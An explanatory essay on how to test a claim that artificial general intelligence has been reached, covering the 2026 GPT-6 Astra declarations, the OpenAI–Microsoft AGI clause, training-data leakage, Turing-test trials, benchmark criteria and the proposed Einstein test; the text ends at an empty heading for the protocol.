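# Testing whether artificial general intelligence has been reached, and checking that the reasoning was the system's own

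## What it means to declare AGI reached

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers disagree about which abilities count and which humans the system has to match, and no regulator or scientific body certifies that a system qualifies. Companies and researchers have begun to declare AGI anyway. Anyone who wants to check such a declaration has to decide what would count as reaching AGI, then check that the system reasoned for itself and didn't repeat something from its training or something a person gave it.

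The most prominent declarations so far came in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said "it might be about this model" on whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, cites the Washington Post as reporting that Brockman thought OpenAI was "there" and left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. He had been less definite before the launch, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one might be the one to cross most people's threshold.

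Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI used Nvidia's chips to train Astra, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang's post also announced the next 400,000 processors. He may be right despite his financial interest, but buyers usually want a check that someone without a stake can run.

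Neither man's statement gave a particular definition, test or evidentiary threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang left this definition out of the September post, and counts two earlier occasions when Huang had declared AGI reached.

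OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* identifies two requirements in this definition, which are breadth across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. The same article notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, so the claim was Brockman's own. OpenAI has a benchmark of economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* observed that the company left it out of those materials. Although the omission proves nothing about Astra, it means that Brockman welcomed the AGI era without a launch-day result on OpenAI's nearest measure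 of AGI.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

In one case, a declaration of AGI had legal force. Under a clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording back to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI had long said that its non-profit board would determine when AGI had arrived. OpenAI was thus entitled to make the declaration and stood to recover its rights by doing so. The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter, which was a weak basis for a court case.

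In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. The account here is second-hand, taken from a TechCrunch summary of the report that Willison quotes. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems with the ability to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This threshold is at least a definite figure, but it is an odd measure of general intelligence, because profit depends on prices and competitors as much as on what a system can do. A company could meet it with one narrow product that everybody needs, or miss it with a general system sold at cost. Judging a system's "ability to generate" profits also requires a forecast, and two parties with opposite interests are unlikely to produce the same one.

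On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that, under a new agreement with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud would last until AGI. Microsoft's rights to the models and products no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. They ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

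On paper, this was the nearest thing yet to a real procedure. It had a claimant, a separate judge and stated consequences, but no standard for the judge to apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for publishing no definition, criteria or names of panel members. It also recalled that earlier that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, had dismissed the idea of awarding oneself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". As late as 27 February 2026, the companies affirmed in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition and the process for applying it remained the same.

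The companies dropped the clause two months later, publishing identical terms on their own sites on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both list revenue-share payments that continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and a Microsoft licence through 2032 that is no longer exclusive. Neither page mentions AGI, so readers had to infer the end of the clause from the phrase about technology progress. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) did so the same day. Brockman later confirmed it at the Astra briefing, where the blog Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces another account of the same exchange, from The New Stack, in which he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". So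 by the time he welcomed the AGI era, the announcement had no effect on payments between the two companies, and nobody had to verify it.

### From a definition to a criterion

The panel's lack of a standard shows why every test of AGI needs to distinguish a definition from a criterion. A definition fixes what a word means, while a criterion states the observable behaviour a system must show, and under what conditions, to count as having reached AGI.

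The Charter's definition of AGI leaves too much open to serve as a test of an actual model. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. "Outperform humans" could mean doing better than the median worker in a trade or the best one, and the definition doesn't specify whether speed and cost count. A tester would have to pick the tasks, measure people on them under the same conditions (the human baseline), decide what margin counts as outperforming, and state how often a person may step in before the system stops being "highly autonomous". Two honest testers could make these choices differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

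People already disagree about whether AGI has been reached. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced its arrival in a 2023 essay, arguing that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Others still don't call these systems general. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness holds that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* and notes that by some older definitions AGI came years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. These people largely agree about what the models do but disagree about which of those facts should settle the matter, and further measurement won't help until someone chooses a criterion.

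In 1950, Alan Turing thought the question of whether a machine is intelligent was too ill-defined to answer, so he replaced it with a test of whether a person conversing with the machine can tell it from another human. Brockman retold this story in an interview with Stratechery. His interviewer thought machines had passed the test long ago and proposed continuous learning as the mark of AGI instead. Criteria that turn out to be too easy tend to be replaced in this way. Whatever its faults, Turing's test gave the two of them a criterion, so they could discuss whether machines had met it.

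Huang's test of a billion-dollar company has the same merit, since anyone can see whether such a company exists. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the matter stays hypothetical until one person builds such a business with an AI model, or an AI agent builds one alone. These are quite different tests. In the first, the human founder may supply judgement throughout, so the outcome would not show how much of the work the model did.

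### Where a model's answers come from

To see why that is hard to find out, it helps to know roughly how developers make a language model. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers cut a vast body of text, the training data, into tokens (words or pieces of words). They feed the function the beginning of a passage, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, this training pushes down the sum

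−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token once it has the first. Each term is close to zero when the model gave the true token a probability close to one, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Over trillions of tokens the procedure builds grammar into the weights and, as Musser describes, considerable knowledge of the world. Developers usually add further stages, in which they train the model on worked examples and reward answers that people or automatic checkers approve.

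Training can make that sum small by encoding either the rule behind a passage or the passage itself in the weights, and the sum can't be used to tell which happened. A model trained on many copies of a proof can reproduce it token by token, and the result looks just like a proof that the model worked out. A tester can't search the model for the proof either, because the weights don't store text in a searchable form.

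So testers care a great deal about what was in the training data and when it ended. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing written is meant to be in that data. Astra's is 30 April 2026, according to *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, a report from the Israeli news site ynet. A problem first devised in June 2026 should therefore be new to Astra. But later material can still get in, because websites revise old pages without changing the date at the top, and developers can add newer material in later stages of training.

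Testers speak of leakage or contamination when a test's answers, or material that reveals them, get into the training data. The most obvious form is a verbatim copy of the answer key, but a translation, a forum thread discussing the solution, or a later textbook that takes the result for granted can also reveal the answers. Such textbooks are a problem for the Einstein test, in which a system has to make a breakthrough using only the knowledge that preceded it. The best-known version asks the system to discover relativity, but current models are trained on the modern internet, which contains the answer in thousands of forms.

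Leakage happens before the test, but a system can also get help while the test runs. Much of this help comes through the harness, the software around the model that sets its prompts, memory, tools and number of tries. "The model's score" nearly always means the score of a model inside some harness, and changing the harness can change the score a lot. On one set of puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another, although, as Business Standard stresses, the model itself had not changed.

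### What "unaided" has to mean

Unaided reasoning means reaching an answer without recalling it and without hints, look-ups or human help beyond what the test's rules allow. Recall means producing an answer because it, or something very close to it, was in the training data. To guard against recall, the tester has to control or inspect the training data, but the company that made the model often controls that data. The tester has more control over help during the test, provided that somebody keeps a full record of the run.

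Help from a well-meaning person is easy to overlook. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, but Halperin supervised it for three hours. Scoring only whether the task was completed would give the model full credit. If the question is whether it can do the task alone, the score should also account for Halperin's supervision.

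The harder problem is that people also reason from what they have learned. Einstein had studied Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism before he wrote his first paper on relativity, and this does not count against the paper. A student who proves a theorem in an exam uses lemmas from the lectures. The examiners want her to have learned the subject, but they forbid her from seeing the questions beforehand or bringing a phone. They can draw that line because the rules state which books and instruments candidates may bring. Without such rules, "unaided" has no definite meaning for a student or a machine.

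A test of AGI needs rules of the same sort, and some of them are open to dispute. One rule must set how closely a training text can match the answer before using that text counts as recall. Most people would say that a model has reasoned if it combines two known results but not if it rewords a paragraph, and many cases fall in between. Bach's complaint about systems that have to read the whole internet suggests a stricter rule, which would also limit how much text a model is trained on.

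Today's models can make considerable progress on hard tasks by writing notes in a scratchpad and reading them back later. Brockman told Stratechery that he considers it a detail whether a system's memory sits in its weights or in such a scratchpad, as long as the whole behaves like something that can learn and adapt. That is reasonable for a user, but a tester has to be stricter, because the scratchpad belongs to the harness, and somebody decided how large it is, what carries over from one step to the next, and whether it starts out empty. A blank scratchpad seems fair to allow, since human candidates get a blank notebook, but the rules have to exclude, before the run begins, any scratchpad in which an engineer has already written advice on how to approach this kind of problem, because that advice is a hint.

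## Choosing the criterion

Rules about scratchpads and look-ups are of little use until the tester has decided what the system must do. Since 1950 researchers have mostly proposed one of five things: holding a conversation, doing people's work, showing a wide range of abilities, learning something new, or making a discovery. Any of these can make a system look more or less capable than it is. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues, and notes that a capable candidate can also look stupid because the procedure is unfamiliar.

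### Conversation

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. People often quote a different pass mark, that interrogators are right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. In the version researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine side by side and has to pick the person. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance.

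In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen argue that the Turing test is still worth using. A high score on a fixed benchmark may reflect memorization, whereas an interrogator can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer. Their own trials, first reported in 2025, are the best evidence on how models perform on the test. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played four five-minute rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness.

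The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each played some games with a minimal prompt and others with a "persona" prompt, an instruction to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

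| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73 percent of its games, more often than it needed to pass. Jones and Bergen repeated the trial with 205 people and longer, 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators still picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent, compared with 17 percent for ELIZA, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

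The persona prompt accounted for much of GPT-4.5's success. Without it, the model fell to 36 percent overall and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen had chosen the prompt and the two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so GPT-4.5 was performing a persona that people had found to work. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The persona prompt therefore counts as help if the test is supposed to show what a system can do unaided.

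Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of that help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment as the human players and had it write its own role prompt. They added only one instruction to the prompt, which was to match the length of the human's answer. They expected judges to identify ChatGPT because the game was in Finnish, which is scarce in training data and has a colloquial form very different from the written one. Of the 36 judges who made a final choice in May 2026, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

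The model therefore met the pass mark, which was that judges' accuracy should not differ significantly from chance. But that mark is easy to meet in a small trial. The score (correct choices minus incorrect ones, as a share of all choices) averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.97, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. With nobody undecided, a score of 0.36 would mean that judges were right 68 percent of the time, so the trial can't rule out that Finns are fairly good at spotting the model. Jones and Bergen's result for GPT-4.5 doesn't have this weakness, because GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above chance in both groups.

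For anyone testing for AGI, the evidence the interrogators used is a bigger worry than the sample size. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 percent of conversations included small talk, while only 12 percent tested knowledge or reasoning. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something, so a model has to feign ignorance to pass. The Finnish judges often took slang as a sign of a human, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing, writing decades before anyone ran the game as a contest, meant it as an illustration within a larger argument.

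Models pass the Turing test in 2026, but this does little to settle whether they have general intelligence. The useful part of Turing's idea is the judge's freedom to ask for anything. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* keeps that freedom in a proposed "Turing-AGI Test", where the judge designs a whole experience for the candidates and doesn't reveal it in advance to the AI or the human subject.

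### Work and everyday tasks

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an employment test to replace the Turing test. A system would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the measure of progress would be the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson reasoned that real human-level AI could automate most paid work. He wanted researchers to build general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, and warned against building a special machine for each.

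A thousand narrow programs could raise the fraction of jobs machines can do as much as one teachable system could, so a tester would have to add the condition that a single system does all the jobs. Nilsson also didn't say what fraction would count as AGI. Jobs are hard to test, too, because most of them mix work on a screen with meetings, errands and responsibility for what goes wrong.

Developers test tasks instead. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, against 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task and its predecessor about 75, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes these times as simulation results. Astra also scored 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks in Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests automating multi-step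 workflows. An employee who failed more than half of such multi-step assignments would soon lose the job. None of these benchmarks measures the fraction of jobs a system can do, as Nilsson wanted, and all of them cover only work done through a screen.

The coffee test takes the opposite approach, requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says people often attribute the test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Anyone can check the result, and because every kitchen is different, the machine can't succeed by memorizing one. But the test measures physical ability as well as intelligence. Many people with severe disabilities would fail it, and a household robot that could do little else might pass. OpenAI's evaluations of Astra cover reasoning, browsing, computer use,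 software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but they don't test whether it could make coffee in a stranger's home.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, drew up a list of ten tasks for a bet about where AI will be at the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its characters' motives and its plot twists, and summarize it without inventing anything
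- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help
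- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

According to AGI Society, the two men treat success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, since the tasks differ so much. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the requirements look more like superintelligence. The objection has some force, because three of the tasks require prize-winning work. A system that completes the other seven must still write a great book or screenplay or make a great discovery to reach eight, and very few people have done any of these.

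Some of the other tasks look close to being achieved in 2026. OpenAI says it used Astra to formalize and verify a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluid flow. This resembles the last task on the list, but formalizing one proof doesn't show that a system can formalize arbitrary proofs. For tasks that use words like "engaging" and "persuasive", someone still has to judge whether the result qualifies.

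### Breadth

The employment test and the list of ten both depend on collecting a broad enough set of things that people do. *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead starts from breadth, rating a system's range of abilities separately from how well it performs. The performance scale begins with "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. A system is "competent" at the median of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone.

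A narrow program, such as a chess engine, can be superhuman at one thing. Morris and colleagues count a system as competent AGI only if it reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and they count learning new skills among those tasks. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI. In their view, a scale lets people discuss progress and risk without first agreeing on when AGI has been reached. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* adds that the scale directs attention to how reliable a system is and how much human intervention it needs.

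The scheme doesn't fix a set of tasks, though, so a rating depends on which ones the rater picks. Diario TI reports that two analysts at the consultancy Forrester class Astra as an early form of competent AGI, citing its learning, collaboration and tool-building. The same analysts admit that what it learns lasts only one session and that its collaboration remains unreliable. A rater who gave more weight to lasting memory could reach a different verdict from the same facts.

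In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg, published a more detailed framework. They listed ten cognitive faculties, including perception, reasoning, memory, learning, attention and social cognition, and proposed evaluating AI systems on all ten (Fortune, 2026).

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, produces an actual number. Its authors, Marcus among them, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing,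 and speed. Each is worth ten points, which the authors divide among smaller tests. If sᵢ is the share of its points that a system earns on ability i, then

AGI score = 10 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) percent,

and the pass mark is 100 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

The main attraction is that psychologists chose these abilities by studying people, so an AI company can't redraw the list to suit its product. The total can also be broken down by ability. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories. That zero is also the best argument against quoting the total alone. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90 percent, yet Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person with amnesia. The equal weights also need defending, since nobody has shown that speed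 matters as much to general intelligence as reasoning does.

### Learning and discovery

Abilities that come from training may be a poor guide to how a system handles situations its training didn't cover, so some researchers make learning itself the criterion. The tester puts the system in an unfamiliar environment and measures how much experience it needs to succeed, usually against a human baseline. The best-known example is ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which Astra's score changed so much with the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games' designers count actions because a completion score alone wouldn't show how efficiently a system learned. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the games measure "a very specific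 part of AGI". He thinks the word "general" probably means that no single test will ever be enough.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants AI to make discoveries as well. In heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he says the system should come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve an equation or settle someone else's conjecture. The Einstein test turns this into a criterion with a known answer. Passing would be impressive, but nearly every human would fail, so failing would be little evidence that a system lacks ordinary human intelligence. Tests of learning and discovery also both require material that the system has not seen in training, and testers need to check that it hasn't.

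### A criterion written to be decidable

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events, and its questions need rules for deciding what happened. Anthony (2020) wrote such rules for AGI in January 2020, in the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. They are a good example because they specify tasks, scores and a judge, and because several years of progress have since made their wording harder to apply.

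Under the rules in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single unified system has to do four things:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
2. score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
3. reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam (the American college admissions test) from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
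4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The Turing clause depends on the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that ended in 2019 without ever awarding its silver medal. Somebody now has to guess what would have won that medal. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games may qualify, but a sceptic may say that the judges were too lenient and the persona prompt too helpful.

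The Winograd sentences and their answers have been on the internet for years, so a high score no longer shows whether a model understands pronouns or has seen the questions. The word "robust" in the Winograd clause might let a judge insist on new sentences, but the rules don't define it.

The mathematics in the SAT clause is now trivial for a leading model, as OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. But the training data of a model trained on much of the internet very likely includes far more than ten SAT exams, so a strict reading of the clause could exclude every current model. Outsiders can rarely check, because they rarely see the training data. The author was right to worry about leakage in 2020, but he chose a limit that developers had no reason to respect and that nobody else could verify. The 75th percentile also fits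 badly with his remark that a typical college-educated person could easily do all four tasks, because three-quarters of students fall below it.

*Montezuma's Revenge* came out in 1984, and players have published maps and walkthroughs of it. In 2020 the clause mainly addressed programs that learned games by trial and error and had no other knowledge. A language model's training data may include the locations of the keys and ladders, which makes the word "learn" hard to apply. Laboratories also have little commercial reason to run the test.

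The rules require a unified system in order to exclude bundles of specialist programs. A system could show its unity by, for example, explaining its reasoning on an SAT problem or reporting its progress during a game. Any chatbot can now talk about its work, including work it passed to another program, so this check excludes very little.

The procedure for settling the question also has flaws. The question can resolve on a demonstration or on a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system could meet the criteria, so a company with an interest in the outcome can supply the evidence in a press release. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote, which is at least a definite way to reach an answer.

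The question's title also changed. The early copy refers to the first "Artificial General Intelligence system", while Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) lists the same four tasks but calls the AI only "weakly general". A harder companion question, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio. Its tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can do.

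In October 2025 the question was still open, with a median forecast of 17 October 2027. By late July 2026 the forecast on Metaculus's own list had slipped to 23 August 2028, although models had improved a great deal meanwhile. Forecasters may have had several reasons, but plausibly they were predicting whether anyone would ever run these particular tests.

### What testers have run on Astra

Researchers often propose tests for general intelligence that nobody runs. On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society published a comparison of the model's results with proposed tests. Its list includes the employment and coffee tests, the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage, the *Levels of AGI* and older ideas such as a robot that takes a university course. It also includes the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to originate something that its designers can't explain from its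 design.

Many of these tests had not been run on Astra. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI, the society separated direct evaluations of Astra from results for earlier systems and from estimates, and marked the abilities for which it had found no comparable evidence. It concluded that the published results did not yet support the claim that Astra had reached AGI.

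That is a finding about the evidence, and Astra might pass some of the missing tests later. The society's treatment of the Navier–Stokes proof is more instructive because it shows why one named system in a fixed harness has to meet the whole criterion, whichever criterion the tester picks. OpenAI says that a stronger internal model found the proof and that Astra only helped to formalize and check it. A reader who credited Astra with both achievements would be scoring the company, since neither model did both. A tester could easily make the same mistake by combining results from one model that passes a Turing test, another that plays the games and a third that writes the code.

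The proposers are responsible for part of the gap. The coffee test has no time limit or set number of homes the machine must visit, and *Levels of AGI* doesn't include a list of tasks, so a tester has to finish designing either one before using it.

### Uneven ability

A tester with a full set of scores for one system still has to decide whether a very high score in one area can make up for a very low one in another. Hassabis thinks it can't. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have ("And I mean all"), and in another interview he said he would want consistent behaviour across every cognitive task. According to heise, he told Alex Kantrowitz of the technology outlet Big Technology that today's models have a "goldfish brain", because what they look up during a session doesn't change the model.

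Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, offered a less strict definition in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. He would count an AI as AGI if it were as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. After trying Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, he concluded that it was "almost" there and called it "Jagged AGI". He uses "jagged" to mean that its ability varies sharply between tasks and within them.

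Mollick's examples show how the gaps have changed. On the first try, Fable turned a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console with six games. When he asked for a business that would make him money, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to build a service for equipment salespeople. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

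Fable designed and wrote a research paper that Mollick rated above what he expects from second-year doctoral students. The paper was 182 pages long because Fable responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. When Fable rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and Fable didn't identify the problem until Mollick complained.

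An average hides this sort of weakness, and in real work the weak part often decides the outcome. Suppose a system succeeds 99 percent of the time at each of nine steps in a project, but only 10 percent of the time at the tenth. Its average success rate is 90 percent, but if the steps succeed or fail independently, it finishes the whole project only about 9 percent of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.10). A human colleague can do the weak step, as Mollick did, but then the system is no longer working alone. A tester who cares about autonomy therefore has good reason to require a minimum score in every area, so that a system passes only if min(s₁, …, s₁₀) reaches some threshold.

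The usual reply is that people's abilities are uneven too, which limits how high the minimum in each area can be. If the minimum in each of ten areas were a score that 75 percent of adults reach, and the areas were independent, only about 6 percent of adults would pass all ten (0.75¹⁰). With a minimum that 95 percent of adults reach, about 60 percent would pass. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real shares would be higher, but measuring them requires giving the same people every part of the test. If most adults fail in at least one area, the minimum is too high for a criterion of human-level ability.

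A minimum also catches weaknesses only in the areas on the list. Fable's trouble with the paper was that it failed to stop when it should have, and none of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* closely matches judging when to stop. A tester could add editorial judgement as an eleventh area, or include a few long projects from start to finish, where missing abilities would show up as failures. The long projects seem the better choice, because the tester doesn't have to name every weakness in advance.

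## Setting up the Einstein test

A scientific discovery is a long project of this kind. The Einstein test uses a past discovery, so the tester already knows the outcome. But setting it up takes a good deal of historical work, and small decisions about dates and wording can make the test much easier or harder.

### Where the idea came from

Demis Hassabis has proposed the test several times, with different dates and targets. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, quotes him asking whether an AI could have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information Einstein had "in the 1900s". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (2025), he called the idea a "back test" and moved the cutoff to 1900. He also added a second target, special relativity, which is Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time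 and motion without gravity. By September 2025, according to The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), he had settled on a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity alone.

The best-known version dates from February 2026. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript of an event at the Indian Institute of Science, Hassabis suggests giving a system a knowledge cutoff of "say 1911" and testing whether it can come up with general relativity. He thought that today's systems couldn't do it and that success was a few years away. He made the same proposal at a summit in New Delhi that week. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported it under the name "Einstein Test" and quoted him as saying that if a system succeeded, "that would be AGI".

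He had been more cautious on Fridman's podcast, where he wanted a system to manage several feats of this sort, such as inventing a game as deep as Go. He would also have given it tens of thousands of ordinary cognitive tasks and let a few hundred leading experts spend a month or two looking for flaws. That is a better criterion for AGI than rediscovery alone because it would also reveal uneven ability.

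Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, reached a similar idea from his own experience. In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls being a straight-A student who could predict exam questions but turned out to be a mediocre researcher. He thinks AI benchmarks have the same limitation as his exams, because they consist of hard questions with known answers, while breakthroughs come from asking what nobody else has asked. In a postscript, he suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it should have no information about, to see whether it starts generating the right questions.

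Using a recent discovery for the test would spare the tester from training a model on old texts. But Wolf estimates that the world produces only one or two such breakthroughs a year, and that Nobel committees usually recognize them only after everyone has assessed their impact. By then, the discovery is in the training data. Everyone already agrees that relativity is important, but to use it, the tester has to remove more than a century of writing about it.

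### The protocol, step by step

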